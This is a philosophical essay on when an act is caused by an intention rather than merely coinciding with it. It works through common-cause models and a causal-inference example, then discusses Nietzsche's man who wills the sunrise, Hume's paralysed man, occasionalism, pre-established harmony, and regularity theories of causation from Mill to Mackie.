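# Inferring intention from behaviour: when does an act come from the will, and when does it only coincide with it?

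## What it means for an act to come from an intention

An intention is a state in which an agent has settled on doing something, or on bringing something about, and which guides the agent's action towards it. People often infer intentions from behaviour, mostly without noticing. If someone fetches his coat and walks to the door, they infer that he means to leave. Philosophers have long asked when that inference is sound, and psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have since built experiments and algorithms around it. The main difficulty is that an agent can intend to do something, and then do it, without doing it because of the intention.

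Suppose a man at a party has decided to leave at eleven. At five to eleven the host asks him to go, and he goes. He may have left because he had planned to, and the request just happened to come at the same time. Or he may have left because the host asked, and would otherwise have lost track of the time and stayed until one. A guest across the room who knew about the plan would see the same departure either way.

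We can split the puzzle into three questions: whether the man intended to leave, whether that intention caused him to leave, and, if he had several intentions that could each have caused him to leave, which of them did.

Whether a person had an intention depends on their state before they moved. An observer usually has to infer that state from the act, which is a poor guide because one act can be described in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar. Davidson took this to be a single action that is intentional when described as flipping the switch or lighting the room, but not when described as warning the burglar. A person can also do something intentionally without intending it. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*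 (2009), a man whose job is to pump water into a house carries on after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to that entry, he poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted the harm.

Whether the intention caused the act is a separate question. The same entry describes someone who intends to skip breakfast and then skips it because he forgets about it. What he intended happened, but he did not skip breakfast intentionally. The party example is slightly more complicated because a man who leaves at his host's request does leave on purpose. His departure comes from a new intention, to do as the host asks, and his earlier plan may have contributed nothing.

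Davidson's argument about which intention a person acted on relies on cases like that of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair of attitudes would make sense of the trip, but he goes for the haircut, not the soda. Davidson held that the only way to explain the difference is that the wish for a haircut, together with the related belief, caused the trip and the wish for soda did not.

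Some philosophers reject the causal reading. They say that an explanation by intention gives the goal of an act, and that the goal is not a cause. They can still tell Larry's two reasons apart by asking what he would have done if one of them had been missing. In their example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, she ate it for her health. The dispute matters less to an observer than one might expect, because both camps would want to know what Larry does when Gus has run out of soda.

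### The terms

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, introduced the subject under three heads: the expression of an intention for the future ("I am going to leave at eleven"), intentional action, and intention in acting. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, glosses acting with an intention as doing something on purpose. An intention is more than a desire. A woman can want clean teeth and believe that going to a dentist is the way to get them, yet not go for years. For the philosopher Michael Bratman, the difference is commitment: intentions control conduct, agents tend to keep them without reconsidering them, and they feed into further reasoning about means. An observer can therefore look for signs of an intention before the act. A man who really intends to leave at eleven might check the time of the last train and turn down a drink at ten to eleven.

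Willing, or volition, is the older term for the mental act of deciding or trying that is supposed to start an action. Anscombe denied that an intention causes the act that carries it out, and some of her followers go further and say that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. That view is hard to square with some mistakes. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn at the first corner is no longer on the way to doing so, and it is hard to say what his walking aims at without mentioning an intention that exists apart from it. Asking whether an intention caused an act makes sense only if intentions are states that can cause things, which is now the more common view, though not a settled one.

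"Act" also needs a definition. Wittgenstein asked what is left when one subtracts the fact that an arm goes up from the fact that someone raises it. Davidson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, counted as an action only what is "intentional under some description". On that definition, an observer who calls something an action has already assumed that it was intentional in some respect, which is part of what the observer wants to find out. It is therefore better to use "act" for the behaviour itself, the departure or the rising arm, whatever produced it.

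Correlation means that two things occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A common cause is a third factor that produces both, so that they are correlated without either causing the other. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who made the idea precise, illustrated it with a theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten. Neither infects the other, but each falls ill with probability 0.8 on a bad night and 0.1 on any other night. Each is ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17 of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289 of nights. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, about two and a half times as high.

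Reichenbach's principle is that a correlation between two events always has one of three sources: the one causes the other, the other causes the one, or they share a common cause. (Quantum mechanics is the best-known source of apparent exceptions.)

An intervention changes one factor independently of its usual causes, to see whether another changes with it. The mercury in a barometer drops before a storm because falling air pressure produces both, so forcing the mercury down by hand doesn't cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out strict conditions for an intervention. It must be the only thing that fixes the factor. It must not affect the outcome by another route, as happens in a drug trial when patients recover because they expect to. It must not stem from anything that affects the outcome separately, and it must leave the outcome's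 other causes unchanged. Randomised trials try to meet these conditions by using something like a coin toss to choose who gets the drug.

Underdetermination means that the evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. If apples cost $1, oranges cost $2 and somebody spent $10 on fruit, he may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and we can't tell which from the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives this example and a causal one. Children who play violent video games might be more aggressive in the playground because the games make them aggressive, because aggressive children seek out such games, or because something like bullying or neglect leads to both.

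### One table, three models

The same thing happens with willing and acting. Suppose an observer could record, on 100 occasions, both whether an agent wills a certain act and whether the act occurs. This is generous, since nobody sees another person's willing directly. The counts are these:

| | Act occurs | No act | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent wills | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent does not will | 5 | 45 | 50 |
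| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The act occurs on 45 of the 50 occasions with willing, a rate of 0.9, and on 5 of the 50 without, a rate of 0.1. Willing and the act each occur on half of all occasions, so if they were independent, they would occur together on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them. They occur together on 0.45, so the correlation is strong. If we treat these frequencies as exact probabilities, leaving no sampling error, each of Reichenbach's three sources of correlation can produce the table.

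In the willing-first model, willing causes the act. The agent wills the act on 50 occasions and doesn't on another 50. Willing gives the act a 0.9 chance of occurring. When the agent doesn't will it, something else, such as a reflex or a shove, still causes it with a chance of 0.1. That yields 50 × 0.9 = 45 acts with willing and 50 × 0.1 = 5 without.

In the earlier-state model, a prior condition of the agent, perhaps restlessness, produces both the willing and the act. The condition is present on 50 occasions. The act follows on all of them, and the agent also wills it on 45. When the condition is absent, the act never occurs, though the agent idly wills it on 5 occasions. The agent therefore wills the act 50 times (45 + 5), and it occurs on 45 of those. It also occurs without being willed on the 5 other occasions when the condition is present.

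In the act-first model, the act starts on 50 occasions for reasons unrelated to the will. On 45 of these, the act then causes the agent to will it. On the 50 occasions with no act, the agent wills it 5 times anyway. The counts are again the same.

If an intervention makes the agent will the act on all 100 occasions, the act occurs on 100 × 0.9 = 90 of them in the willing-first model. In the earlier-state model, the act occurs only on the 50 occasions when the restlessness is present, because forcing the willing doesn't change the restlessness that normally causes it. In the act-first model, the act still starts on 50 occasions. If an intervention instead prevents the willing on all 100 occasions, the act occurs on 10, 50 and 50 occasions in the three models respectively.

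| Model | Chance of the act when the agent is seen to will | Chance when someone makes the agent will | Chance when someone prevents the willing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willing-first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Earlier-state | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act-first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models disagree only about what would happen if someone made the agent will the act on the 50 occasions when he did not. On the other 50 he willed it anyway, so making him will it changes nothing, and the act occurs on 45 of them. For the disputed 50, the willing-first model implies 45 acts and its two rivals imply 5. The counts are compatible with any number from 0 to 50, so the chance of the act when someone makes the agent will it could lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.95. The act could also depend partly on the willing and partly on an earlier state. A million more observations in the same proportions would not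 narrow the range.

This result does not depend on the particular numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) reports that, in general, when variables have a limited set of values, such as yes and no, observational data cannot distinguish between models that imply the same pattern of dependence without further assumptions about how causes combine. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about seeing, doing and what would have happened into three levels, and holds that purely observational data cannot answer questions about doing. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observations do not determine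 the results of interventions.

However, the direction of causation can sometimes be recovered from the distribution alone if both variables vary continuously and their relation has the right mathematical form. So an observer who could measure how strongly the agent wills the act might do better than one who records only whether the agent wills it. But the standard results of this kind assume that no unmeasured factor drives both variables, and in the earlier-state model such a factor does.

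Even a successful experiment would not quite settle the case of the man at the party, because he left only once. Suppose the willing-first model is right. If the willing were prevented, the act would still occur on 10 occasions in 100. On five of those it already occurred without willing, so the other five must be among the 50 on which the agent did will. Of the 45 acts that accompanied willing, then, at most 5 would have happened anyway, and at least 40 depended on it. The chance that one of the 45, picked at random, depended on the willing is therefore at least 40/45, or about 0.89. That is good evidence about a single act, but not proof. Also, when there is a backup cause, an intention can produce an act that would have happened without it.

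Four kinds of further evidence could help to separate the models. Intervention is the most direct, since it distinguishes 0.9 from 0.5, but it must affect the act only through the willing, and a person told to will a movement may move because of the instruction instead. Timing counts against the act-first model if the willing regularly begins before the act, but not against the earlier-state model. Knowledge of the physical route from brain to muscle could show whether the willing lies on that route or on a side branch. It could also show whether the route is of the right sort, since an intention that merely makes a man's hand shake has not made him wave. The agent's own report may be the best evidence about which of several intentions led to the act, as with Larry's haircut, but an agent whose willing came after the act could sincerely report that it came before.

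## Nietzsche's man who wills the sunrise

Section 124 of Friedrich Nietzsche's *Daybreak* (1881), which J. M. Kennedy translated as *The Dawn of Day* (Nietzsche, 1911), describes three men we would laugh at. The first steps out of his room at the minute of sunrise and says that he wills the sun to rise. The second cannot stop a wheel and says that he wants it to roll. The third, a wrestler whose opponent has thrown him, says, "Here I lie, but here I wish to lie." Nietzsche then asks whether we ever do anything different when we say "I will".

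In the German, all three men say *ich will*, which can mean "I will" or "I want", and Nietzsche repeats the phrase in his closing question. Kennedy translates it as "it is my will" for the sun and "I wish" everywhere else, so an English reader can easily miss that the question is about the phrase the three men have just misused.

### Three different mistakes

The man at sunrise wills something that has its own cause. On a single morning, his willing and the sunrise just coincide. Arthur Schopenhauer, whose work Nietzsche knew well, described a similar case in which someone steps out of his front door and a tile falls from the roof and hits him. The tile falls after he steps out, but his stepping out does not cause it to fall. Schmidt and Kaufmann (2015), in *Kommentar zu Nietzsches Morgenröthe, Kommentar zu Nietzsches Idyllen aus Messina*, take Nietzsche to be alluding to this tile a few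 sections later, when he writes about a slate that falls from a roof.

Suppose the man wills the sunrise on 80 mornings out of 100 and stays in bed on the other 20. His willing is uncorrelated with the sunrise when we compare days, because the sun rises on all 100, but very strongly correlated with it when we compare minutes. A hundred days contain 144,000 minutes. If we count each sunrise as lasting one minute, the sun rises in 100 of them, and the man wills it in 80 of those 100 and in no others. The chance of a sunrise is therefore 100% in a minute when he wills it and about 1 in 7,200 in a minute when he does not. The correlation arises because the earth's turning first lightens the sky, which gets him out of his room, and then brings up the sun. This is the earlier-state model of the previous section, in which a third factor produces both the willing and the event.

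The order is reversed with the wheel. The man wants it to roll only after he finds that he can't stop it. If it had stopped, he would presumably have claimed to want that instead. This fits the act-first model, except that the rolling is not his act.

The wrestler's will also comes after the event, but the event happened to his own body, and he was trying to prevent it a moment earlier. A spectator who watched the fight knows this, while one who arrives late sees a man lying on a mat who says he wants to be there, and has no obvious reason to doubt him. If the wrestler's opponent lets go and he stays down, he may then be lying there because he wants to, whereas the sunrise man's wish can never make the sun rise. The wrestler is probably also saving face. Nietzsche thought this motive had wider effects, and writes in section 128 that pride and the sense of power are the parents of the doctrine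 of free will.

### The argument behind the joke

Nietzsche gives no argument in section 124, but one can put one together from what he says nearby:

1. Each of the three men wills an event that his willing did not produce.
2. All that each man has to go on is that the willing and the event went together.
3. Someone who raises an arm also has nothing to go on except that the willing and the movement went together.
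4. So he has no better grounds than the three men for saying that his willing produced the event.

This is a conclusion about evidence. In his closing question, Nietzsche hints at a stronger claim, that willing never produces what we will. That doesn't follow, because a belief held on poor grounds can still be true, as when someone guesses correctly that it is raining.

Section 121 supports the third step. Nietzsche compares the intellect to a mirror in which one thing regularly follows another. We call this cause and effect, he says, but we have seen only images of causes and effects, which show us nothing beyond the sequence. (David Hume had argued something similar in the eighteenth century.) If Nietzsche is right, looking inward can't show us that the willing makes the arm go up.

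But this applies to every cause. The joke about the sunrise works because we know that the earth's rotation, not the man, makes the sun rise. If we only ever see sequences, though, our belief about the earth has no better support than his belief about his will. Section 121 therefore can't show that the will is a worse candidate for a cause than anything else. To single out the will, Nietzsche needs a further reason to think that something else produces our acts.

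In section 129, Nietzsche writes that when we deliberate, we picture the consequences of several actions in turn and compare them. The comparison gives us only one motive for one of the actions. When we finally act, something else often influences us: habit, a little encouragement from someone we fear or love, a preference for whatever is easiest, a trivial event that stirs the imagination, a physical influence, or a whim. Nietzsche thinks these motives probably struggle with each other too, but that we can't see the struggle, so we find out what we do in the end without learning which motive won.

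For example, a woman works out that cycling to work is cheaper and healthier than taking the bus. She decides to cycle and does so, but she also dislikes a neighbour who waits at the bus stop, and without the neighbour she would have kept taking the bus despite the advantages of cycling. She has done what she intended, but she would sincerely give the wrong explanation for it. On this view, Davidson's Larry would be in no position to tell us that he went to the barber for a haircut and not for cream soda.

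Schopenhauer had described something similar, in a passage that Schmidt and Kaufmann quote. We believe that we have left something undone for moral reasons, and learn afterwards that only fear held us back, because we do it as soon as the danger has gone. This example supports Nietzsche in that the motive was hidden from introspection, but undermines him in that the motive came to light when circumstances removed the danger. Nietzsche's friend Paul Rée wrote in 1875 that behind every action lies a mosaic of motives, which the philosopher can't analyse as a chemist analyses a substance. Schopenhauer's case suggests that a crude analysis is possible, by removing one motive and seeing whether the action changes.

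In section 130, which is more speculative, Nietzsche writes that people believe in two realms, one of purposes and one of chance, and that chance keeps falling into the realm of purposes like a slate from a roof. Possibly, he suggests, there is only one realm. He imagines the iron hands of necessity shaking a dice-box forever, so that some throws are bound to look exactly like the results of a purpose. Five dice come up all sixes about once in 7,776 throws, so 100,000 throws should include about 13 such results, and someone who saw only those 13 would suspect a trick. Our own voluntary acts may be throws of this kind. To go beyond "possibly", Nietzsche says, we would need to have played dice with Proserpine, the queen of the underworld, at her own table.

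The dice explain a single well-aimed act better than they explain a person who can aim well on demand. Someone who finds a new way to work whenever roadworks close the old one would need a lucky throw every time. Given unlimited time, the dice might produce a creature that reliably finds its way, but its purposes could still be effective even though they arose by accident. Nietzsche himself holds, in section 122, that sight was not the eye's first purpose and that pure chance helped to put it together. Animals can still see with their eyes, and a will with an equally accidental origin could move an arm.

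### Where the comparison breaks down

The sun rises even when the man stays in bed, whereas an arm usually stays down unless its owner wills it to go up. He also can't choose when the sun rises. If we ask him to will a sunrise at midnight, nothing happens, but most people can raise an arm at midnight. If arms went up at fixed times regardless of what anyone wanted, and people had merely learned to will the movement at the right minute, we could tell because arms would also go up when nobody willed it, just as the sun rose on the 20 mornings the man stayed in bed.

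A defender of Nietzsche can reply that the earth was the wrong choice of hidden cause, because it keeps turning whatever the man does. If the hidden cause were instead a drive that comes and goes, like the restlessness in the earlier-state model, the observed frequencies could not rule it out. Introspection might not reveal the drive either, since Nietzsche says in section 119 that people can barely name even their more common drives and know nothing about how strong they are.

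I think this reply succeeds as a defence of a possibility, but it gives up most of what made the sunrise persuasive.

We laugh at the man who wills the sunrise because we know what makes the sun rise and that his willing plays no part in it. We don't know what causes the behaviour attributed to the supposed drive, or whether the drive plays any part in it.

Even if the drive exists, it might produce the movement through the willing. Restlessness makes a man want to stand up, and the wanting gets him to his feet. He did not choose to be restless, so in a sense the wanting was not up to him, but without it he would have stayed in his chair. Nietzsche tells an imaginary sceptic in section 120 that "you are being done at every moment", and that people have always mistaken the passive for the active. That could be true of the restless man even if his willing is a cause of what he does. To show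 that the willing has no effect, one would have to show that the drive moves the body without it.

Suppose a woman agrees to raise her left arm if a stranger's coin lands heads and her right arm if it lands tails. If a hidden state produces both her willing and, by a separate route, her movement, that state must vary with the coin, select the correct arm and guide it upwards. But a state that settles what she will do and guides her in doing it is an intention, as we have been using the word. On this reply, then, her intention would still cause the movement, and only her conscious experience of willing would play no part in causing it.

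Some interpreters credit Nietzsche's drives with abilities of roughly this kind. Constâncio (2023), in *What we are at liberty to do*, argues that for Nietzsche drives perceive the world, mostly without consciousness. A note from Nietzsche's papers describes them as "selective, intelligent, attentive". Paul Katsafanas, in *The Nietzschean Self*, attributes to Nietzsche the view that conscious mental states have conceptual content and unconscious ones do not. That would make the coin harder to deal with, because following a rule such as "left for heads" seems to require concepts, and therefore a conscious state.

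### Did Nietzsche deny that the will does anything?

Scholars disagree about how strong a claim Nietzsche meant to make. Leiter (2009), in *Nietzsche's Philosophy of Action*, attributes to him the view that the conscious experience of willing is epiphenomenal, meaning that it is a by-product that does not help cause the action that follows, just as a car's shadow moves with the car but does not push it. *Nietzsche's Theory of the Will*, an earlier paper by Leiter, says that the experience is not causally connected to the action, or at least not in a way that would justify holding people morally responsible. This qualified claim is much weaker, because it allows that the restless man's wish to stand up might get him out of his chair without being the sort of cause that makes him deserve praise or blame.

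The best evidence for the stronger claim is the section on false causality in *Twilight of the Idols*, which Nietzsche wrote in 1888. There he says that the will no longer moves anything but merely accompanies events, and that it can also be absent. This almost describes the man at sunrise. Nietzsche had been thinking along these lines since at least the summer of 1880. Schmidt and Kaufmann report that he wondered in a notebook that summer whether we should say "it happens" instead of "I will", and predicted that people would one day recognise that it is a prejudice to apply the idea of willing to ourselves.

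Section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) is harder to interpret. Nietzsche argues that willing looks simple only because we have one word for it. It includes several sensations, a commanding thought and the feeling of being in command. The person who wills both commands and obeys, but he tends to overlook the obeying and so believes that willing is enough for action. Nietzsche adds that we mostly will only when we expect obedience, which makes the success look necessary. The man who waits for dawn before he wills the sunrise also wills only what he expects to happen. This fits Leiter's reading, since it explains how we could come to overrate a feeling. But Constâncio takes the commanding and obeying to be relations of power between a person's drives, so on his account something real commands, even if it is not a conscious self.

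Kant held that impulses affect the will without determining it, so a self-conscious agent can check a desire and decide whether to act on it. In *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, Katsafanas interprets Nietzsche as accepting that reflection can affect what we do, but denying that we can step outside the influence of our drives while we reflect. He describes a standard reading on which Nietzsche is simply Kant's opposite and our actions come from a chaotic mix of largely unconscious desires and drives, but he thinks this contrast is too simple.

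*Daybreak* itself offers some support for this more moderate view. In section 560, which Constâncio discusses at length, Nietzsche says that we are free to tend our drives as a gardener tends plants, and that few people know it. Constâncio counts section 124 among Nietzsche's rejections of free will, but he treats whether consciousness has any effect on what we do as a separate question. In section 109, Nietzsche lists six ways to fight a craving, among them avoiding opportunities, indulging it until it disgusts us and taking on some exhausting task. He adds that whether we want to fight the craving at all is beyond our power, and that the intellect is only the blind instrument of a rival craving. But an instrument still contributes to the result, just as a knife is a cause of the cut even though a hand moves it.

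Section 129 is perhaps the most awkward text for the view that consciousness contributes nothing. Nietzsche says there that by calculating the consequences he has added a motive to the struggle, even though he can't see how the struggle goes. *Twilight of the Idols* says that the will merely accompanies events. The two texts conflict if "the will" includes all conscious deliberation, but they need not if it means only the experience of willing, which is what Leiter calls epiphenomenal. Nietzsche could then hold that a man leaves a party partly because he has worked out when the last train goes, but that the feeling of deciding, as he gets up, does not cause him to leave.

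## Hume's paralysed man and the difference between regularity and cause

David Hume argued in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* (1748) that attending more closely to the feeling of deciding can't show us whether it is only a by-product of whatever makes us act, because the feeling is the same whether or not the act follows. His example is a man whose arm is suddenly paralysed. At first the man often tries to move the arm in the usual way, and Hume says that he is then as conscious of a power to command it as a healthy man is.

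The argument has four steps:

1. The palsied man feels as much power over his arm as a healthy man feels over his.
2. Consciousness never deceives, so anyone who is conscious of a power has that power.
3. The palsied man has no power over his arm, so a power can't be what he is conscious of.
4. The healthy man's experience is the same, so he isn't conscious of a power either.

The second step is doubtful. A traveller who sees a lake and one who sees a mirage may be unable to tell their experiences apart, but the first still sees a lake. In the same way, the healthy man might feel a real power while the paralysed man only seems to. The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that neither man can learn from the feeling alone that his arm will move. In the healthy man's case the movement nearly always follows the feeling, but he knows this from having seen and felt his arm move thousands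 of times. Hume concludes that we learn the influence of our will "from experience alone".

*Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency* (Wood, 2014) suggests that Hume was arguing against Charles Mayne. Mayne had claimed in 1728 that the mind knows of its power to choose before it has ever used it, and that nobody could lose such a power without noticing. Hume's palsied man is a counterexample to the second claim, because he doesn't notice the loss until his arm fails to move.

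Wood shows that examples like Hume's had been around for a long time, though some modern critics find his contrived. In 1675 Arnold Geulincx described a man who goes to bed healthy and whose arm becomes paralysed in his sleep. In the morning he tries to reach for his shirt and is conscious of doing just what he does on other mornings, but his hand lies limp on the bed. John Locke wrote in a letter that a paralysed man's willing is as complete as it was when he could still move his hand.

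If someone can will a movement that doesn't happen, the willing and the movement seem to be separate events, and we can ask whether one causes the other. Philosophers who follow Anscombe deny that we can divide an action this way. They can say that the paralysed man's attempt is what is left when an action fails, and that a successful action need not include it as a part, just as seeing a lake does not consist of a mirage plus a lake. The paralysed man's case makes the division plausible but doesn't prove it.

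### What we would know if we perceived the power

Hume's other arguments depend on a demanding standard for perceiving a power. He thinks that someone who perceived the power in a cause would know what about the cause produced the effect, and could predict the effect without ever having seen it. He then looks for facts about the will that we don't know but would know if we perceived its power.

Hume begins with the union of mind and body. To perceive how willing moves an arm, we would have to know how a mind can act on matter, and we have no idea. Hume says that if a secret wish could move mountains or control the planets, this would be no harder to understand than our ability to move our limbs. So for Hume, Nietzsche's man who wills the sunrise could learn of his mistake only from experience, not by thinking about the nature of willing.

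The next argument concerns the limits of the will. We can move our tongue and fingers at will, but not our heart or liver. If we perceived a power in the first case and its absence in the second, we could explain the difference, but we can only report it. Most people can't wiggle their ears, and nobody knows whether they can until they try.

Hume's last argument comes from anatomy. When a man wills to walk, his willing first affects his nerves, muscles and animal spirits, and perhaps something smaller still. Hume's contemporaries believed that animal spirits were a fluid that ran through the nerves. Each event produces another until the leg moves, so the man neither intends nor knows about the immediate effect of his willing. Hume argues that a power is always a power to produce some effect, so we can't be conscious of the power if we don't know its effect.

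The philosopher Edward Craig objects that Hume's standard is too strict. It seems possible to feel a power without understanding how it works, just as someone can feel that a stove is hot without knowing about molecules. Wood replies that this standard suits Hume's purpose of finding out where our general concept of a cause comes from. For the ordinary belief that we move our own arms, Hume thinks it is enough that the movement regularly follows the willing.

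The will may still move the arm, just as a driver can start a car without knowing how the engine works. Hume himself says we know from common experience that the motion follows the command of the will. He denies only that we perceive any tie between the two. Events, he writes, "seem conjoined, but never connected," and he says the same about billiard balls.

Where, then, does the idea of a connection come from? Hume points out that someone who sees one billiard ball strike another for the first time can say only that the second moved after the first arrived. After many such collisions he calls them connected. Nothing in the balls is different, but he has acquired a habit of expecting the second event when he sees the first, and he feels this habit as a connection. (The psychologist Daniel Wegner later built on this idea to explain when people feel that they have caused something.)

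Hume gives two definitions of a cause. Under the first, A causes B if B follows A and all objects similar to A are followed by objects similar to B. Under the second, A causes B if B follows A and the appearance of A always makes us think of B. The first definition describes a pattern in the world, and the second describes a habit of the mind. Two objects can meet the second definition but not the first, because people sometimes expect a pattern that doesn't exist.

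### Two systems without a causal link

If we observe only that movements follow willing, other accounts of the same observations are possible. Seventeenth-century philosophers developed two in detail.

The French priest Nicolas Malebranche defended occasionalism, the view that God is the only true cause. As Wood explains, Malebranche counted something as a true cause only if the mind perceives a necessary connection between it and its effect. We can conceive of a man willing to raise his arm while the arm stays where it is, but not of an all-powerful God willing a body to move while the body stays still. So the man's willing is merely the occasion on which God raises his arm, just as one billiard ball's arrival is the occasion on which God moves another.

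Malebranche also used the argument from anatomy. He observed that people who have never heard of nerves move their arms well, often better than people who have studied nerves. He inferred that someone else must be moving their arms, since they don't know how to do it themselves.

Hume has two main replies. The first is that a theory so remote from common experience should make us distrust the reasoning behind it, however logical each step may look. He says we are "got into fairy land" long before we reach the end. The second is more precise. Malebranche rejects the power of bodies and human minds because he can't understand how it would operate, but we understand no better how God's will moves a body. Our idea of God's mind comes from reflection on our own, and Hume has just argued that we perceive no power there. If ignorance were a good reason to deny a power, we would have to deny God's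 as well.

This removes Malebranche's reason for thinking that God, rather than the arm's owner, causes the arm to move. It doesn't show that occasionalism is false, and neither could any record of what people willed and how they moved.

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disliked the constant divine activity that occasionalism requires. In 1696 he explained his alternative by imagining two clocks that always agree, which could happen in three ways. One clock might influence the other, as the physicist Christiaan Huygens had found with two pendulums hung from the same beam. A craftsman might keep correcting them. Or he might have built both so well that they stay in agreement without any contact. Leibniz thought that mind and body agree in this third way, and his theory is known as pre-established harmony. When a woman wills to raise her arm at noon, her willing follows from earlier states of her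 mind, and the movement of her arm follows from earlier states of her body. The two match because God created them to do so.

In the terms of the earlier-state model, God's design is a common cause of the willing and the movement. Unlike restlessness, the design can match every detail of every act, because God foresaw them all.

### Feeling one's own effort

A natural objection to Hume is that we feel ourselves act. When we push at a jammed door, we feel effort, and it doesn't feel like one event followed by another.

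In a note, Hume considers whether our idea of power comes from the feeling of effort. He replies that we often attribute power where we suppose no effort, as when an idea comes to mind the moment we want it, and that we know only from experience what follows the feeling. Someone who had never pushed anything could not work out from the feeling that a door was about to open. Hume admits, though, that the feeling contributes a great deal to the everyday, inaccurate idea of power.

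The early nineteenth-century French philosopher Maine de Biran thought that Hume had misdescribed the experience. He argued that in effort we feel the will acting and the body resisting at the same time, rather than noticing a willing and then waiting to see what the muscles do. If he is right, a person can know that she is a cause from a single effort, without relying on past successes. He could say that the paralysed man feels no resistance from his arm, and so has only a wish to move it or a memory of effort.

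This makes the feeling of effort depend on a real exchange between will and muscle. William James examined that idea in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) and concluded that the feeling comes from the body. On his account, we feel tightened muscles, pressure in the joints and held breath, which are all effects of a movement that has already begun. He cited a patient of the French physician Octave Landry who had lost the feeling in his limbs but could still move them. With his eyes closed, the man couldn't tell whether a movement he had tried to make was large or small, or had happened at all. If Landry prevented the movement, the patient didn't notice and supposed his limb was where he had meant to put it.

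Landry's patient is in some ways a better example than Hume's paralysed man. The patient's muscles and motor nerves still worked, so his willing was as effective as anyone's when nobody interfered, but he couldn't feel whether it had succeeded. James also used the neurologist David Ferrier's observation that people paralysed on one side may clench the good fist without realising it when they try to clench the bad one. So a paralysed man may feel a normal effort because he is making one with another part of his body.

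James probably went too far in tracing the whole experience to signals from the body. In 2006 Simon Gandevia and colleagues reported an experiment in which they temporarily paralysed and numbed volunteers' hands. When the volunteers tried to bend the wrist, they felt the hand move, though it stayed still. The command to move thus seems to affect what people feel even when no signal comes back. This doesn't help Maine de Biran much, because the movement that the volunteers felt was not taking place. (Nor did James conclude that willing is idle. He thought that consciousness does affect what we do, but not on the ground that we can feel it happening.)

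### Regularities that are not causes

If we can't perceive causes directly, perhaps causation is nothing more than events of one kind always following events of another. This is the regularity theory, which takes Hume's first definition as an account of what causation is. Scholars disagree about whether Hume himself held it.

A man wills the sun to rise on 80 mornings, and it rises every time. A healthy woman wills her arm to rise, and it usually does, but now and then it doesn't because she has slept on it or somebody is holding it down. In its simple form, the regularity theory seems to count the man's willing as a cause and the woman's as something less, which is wrong in both cases.

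In his earlier *Treatise*, Hume required a cause to come before its effect and to be next to it in space and time, directly or through a chain of intermediate events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains. This requirement might rule out the man's willing as a cause, because he is about 150 million kilometres from the sun. But it doesn't rule out the end of the night as the cause of the beginning of the day, for example, because those events really are next to each other.

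Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Active Powers of the Human Mind* (1788), objected that experience tells us what is and what was, but not what must be. The sun and stars have always risen in the east, he wrote, yet nobody thinks the earth had to turn the way it does. Elsewhere in the book he argued that if a cause were whatever regularly precedes something, night would be the cause of day and day the cause of night, since no two things have followed each other more constantly since the world began.

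John Stuart Mill's answer starts from a more careful account of what a cause is. *Of The Law Of Universal Causation* (1843) argues that an effect almost always follows from a set of conditions, some positive and some negative, rather than from a single earlier event. If a man eats a dish and dies, we say the dish killed him, but his constitution and state of health may have been just as necessary. Strictly speaking, the cause is the whole set of conditions, including the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect.

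On this account, the cause of the woman's arm rising is her willing together with working nerves and muscles and the absence of anyone holding it down. The palsied man lacks one of these conditions, so his failure is no exception to the regularity. Mill can also explain why we single out the willing as the cause. The nerves and muscles had been in place for years, and the willing was the last condition to be met. He warns that singling out one condition is capricious, and that the last to arrive has no closer relation to the effect than the others.

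Mill deals with night and day by adding that the sequence must be unconditional. Day follows night only as long as the sun rises; otherwise the night might go on forever. But if the sun is above the horizon and still shining, and nothing opaque is in the way, it is day whatever came before. So the cause of day is the sun and its position. The sunrise man's willing fails the same test, because the turning earth and the shining sun are enough to produce the sunrise without him.

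To apply the word "unconditional", we have to say what would happen if the sun stopped rising, and no list of actual mornings contains that information. Mill would reply that it comes from the laws of nature, which are themselves only the most general regularities. On a later version of this idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Frank Ramsey and David Lewis, the laws are the generalisations that appear in whichever description of the world best balances simplicity and informativeness. Such a description would include the laws of planetary motion but not the fact that cocks crow before dawn.

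J. L. Mackie developed Mill's theory of causation and published his full account in 1974. A house may burn down because of a short circuit, oxygen and the lack of a sprinkler, or because of an arsonist, petrol and oxygen. Each combination is sufficient for the fire, but neither is necessary, because the other could also cause it. The short circuit is an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition, or an INUS condition. For Mackie, a cause is at least an INUS condition, and the rest of its combination must also be present. Willing an arm to rise fits this description well. It is not sufficient without nerves, but the combination would fail if it were removed. The combination is not necessary, because somebody else could lift the arm.

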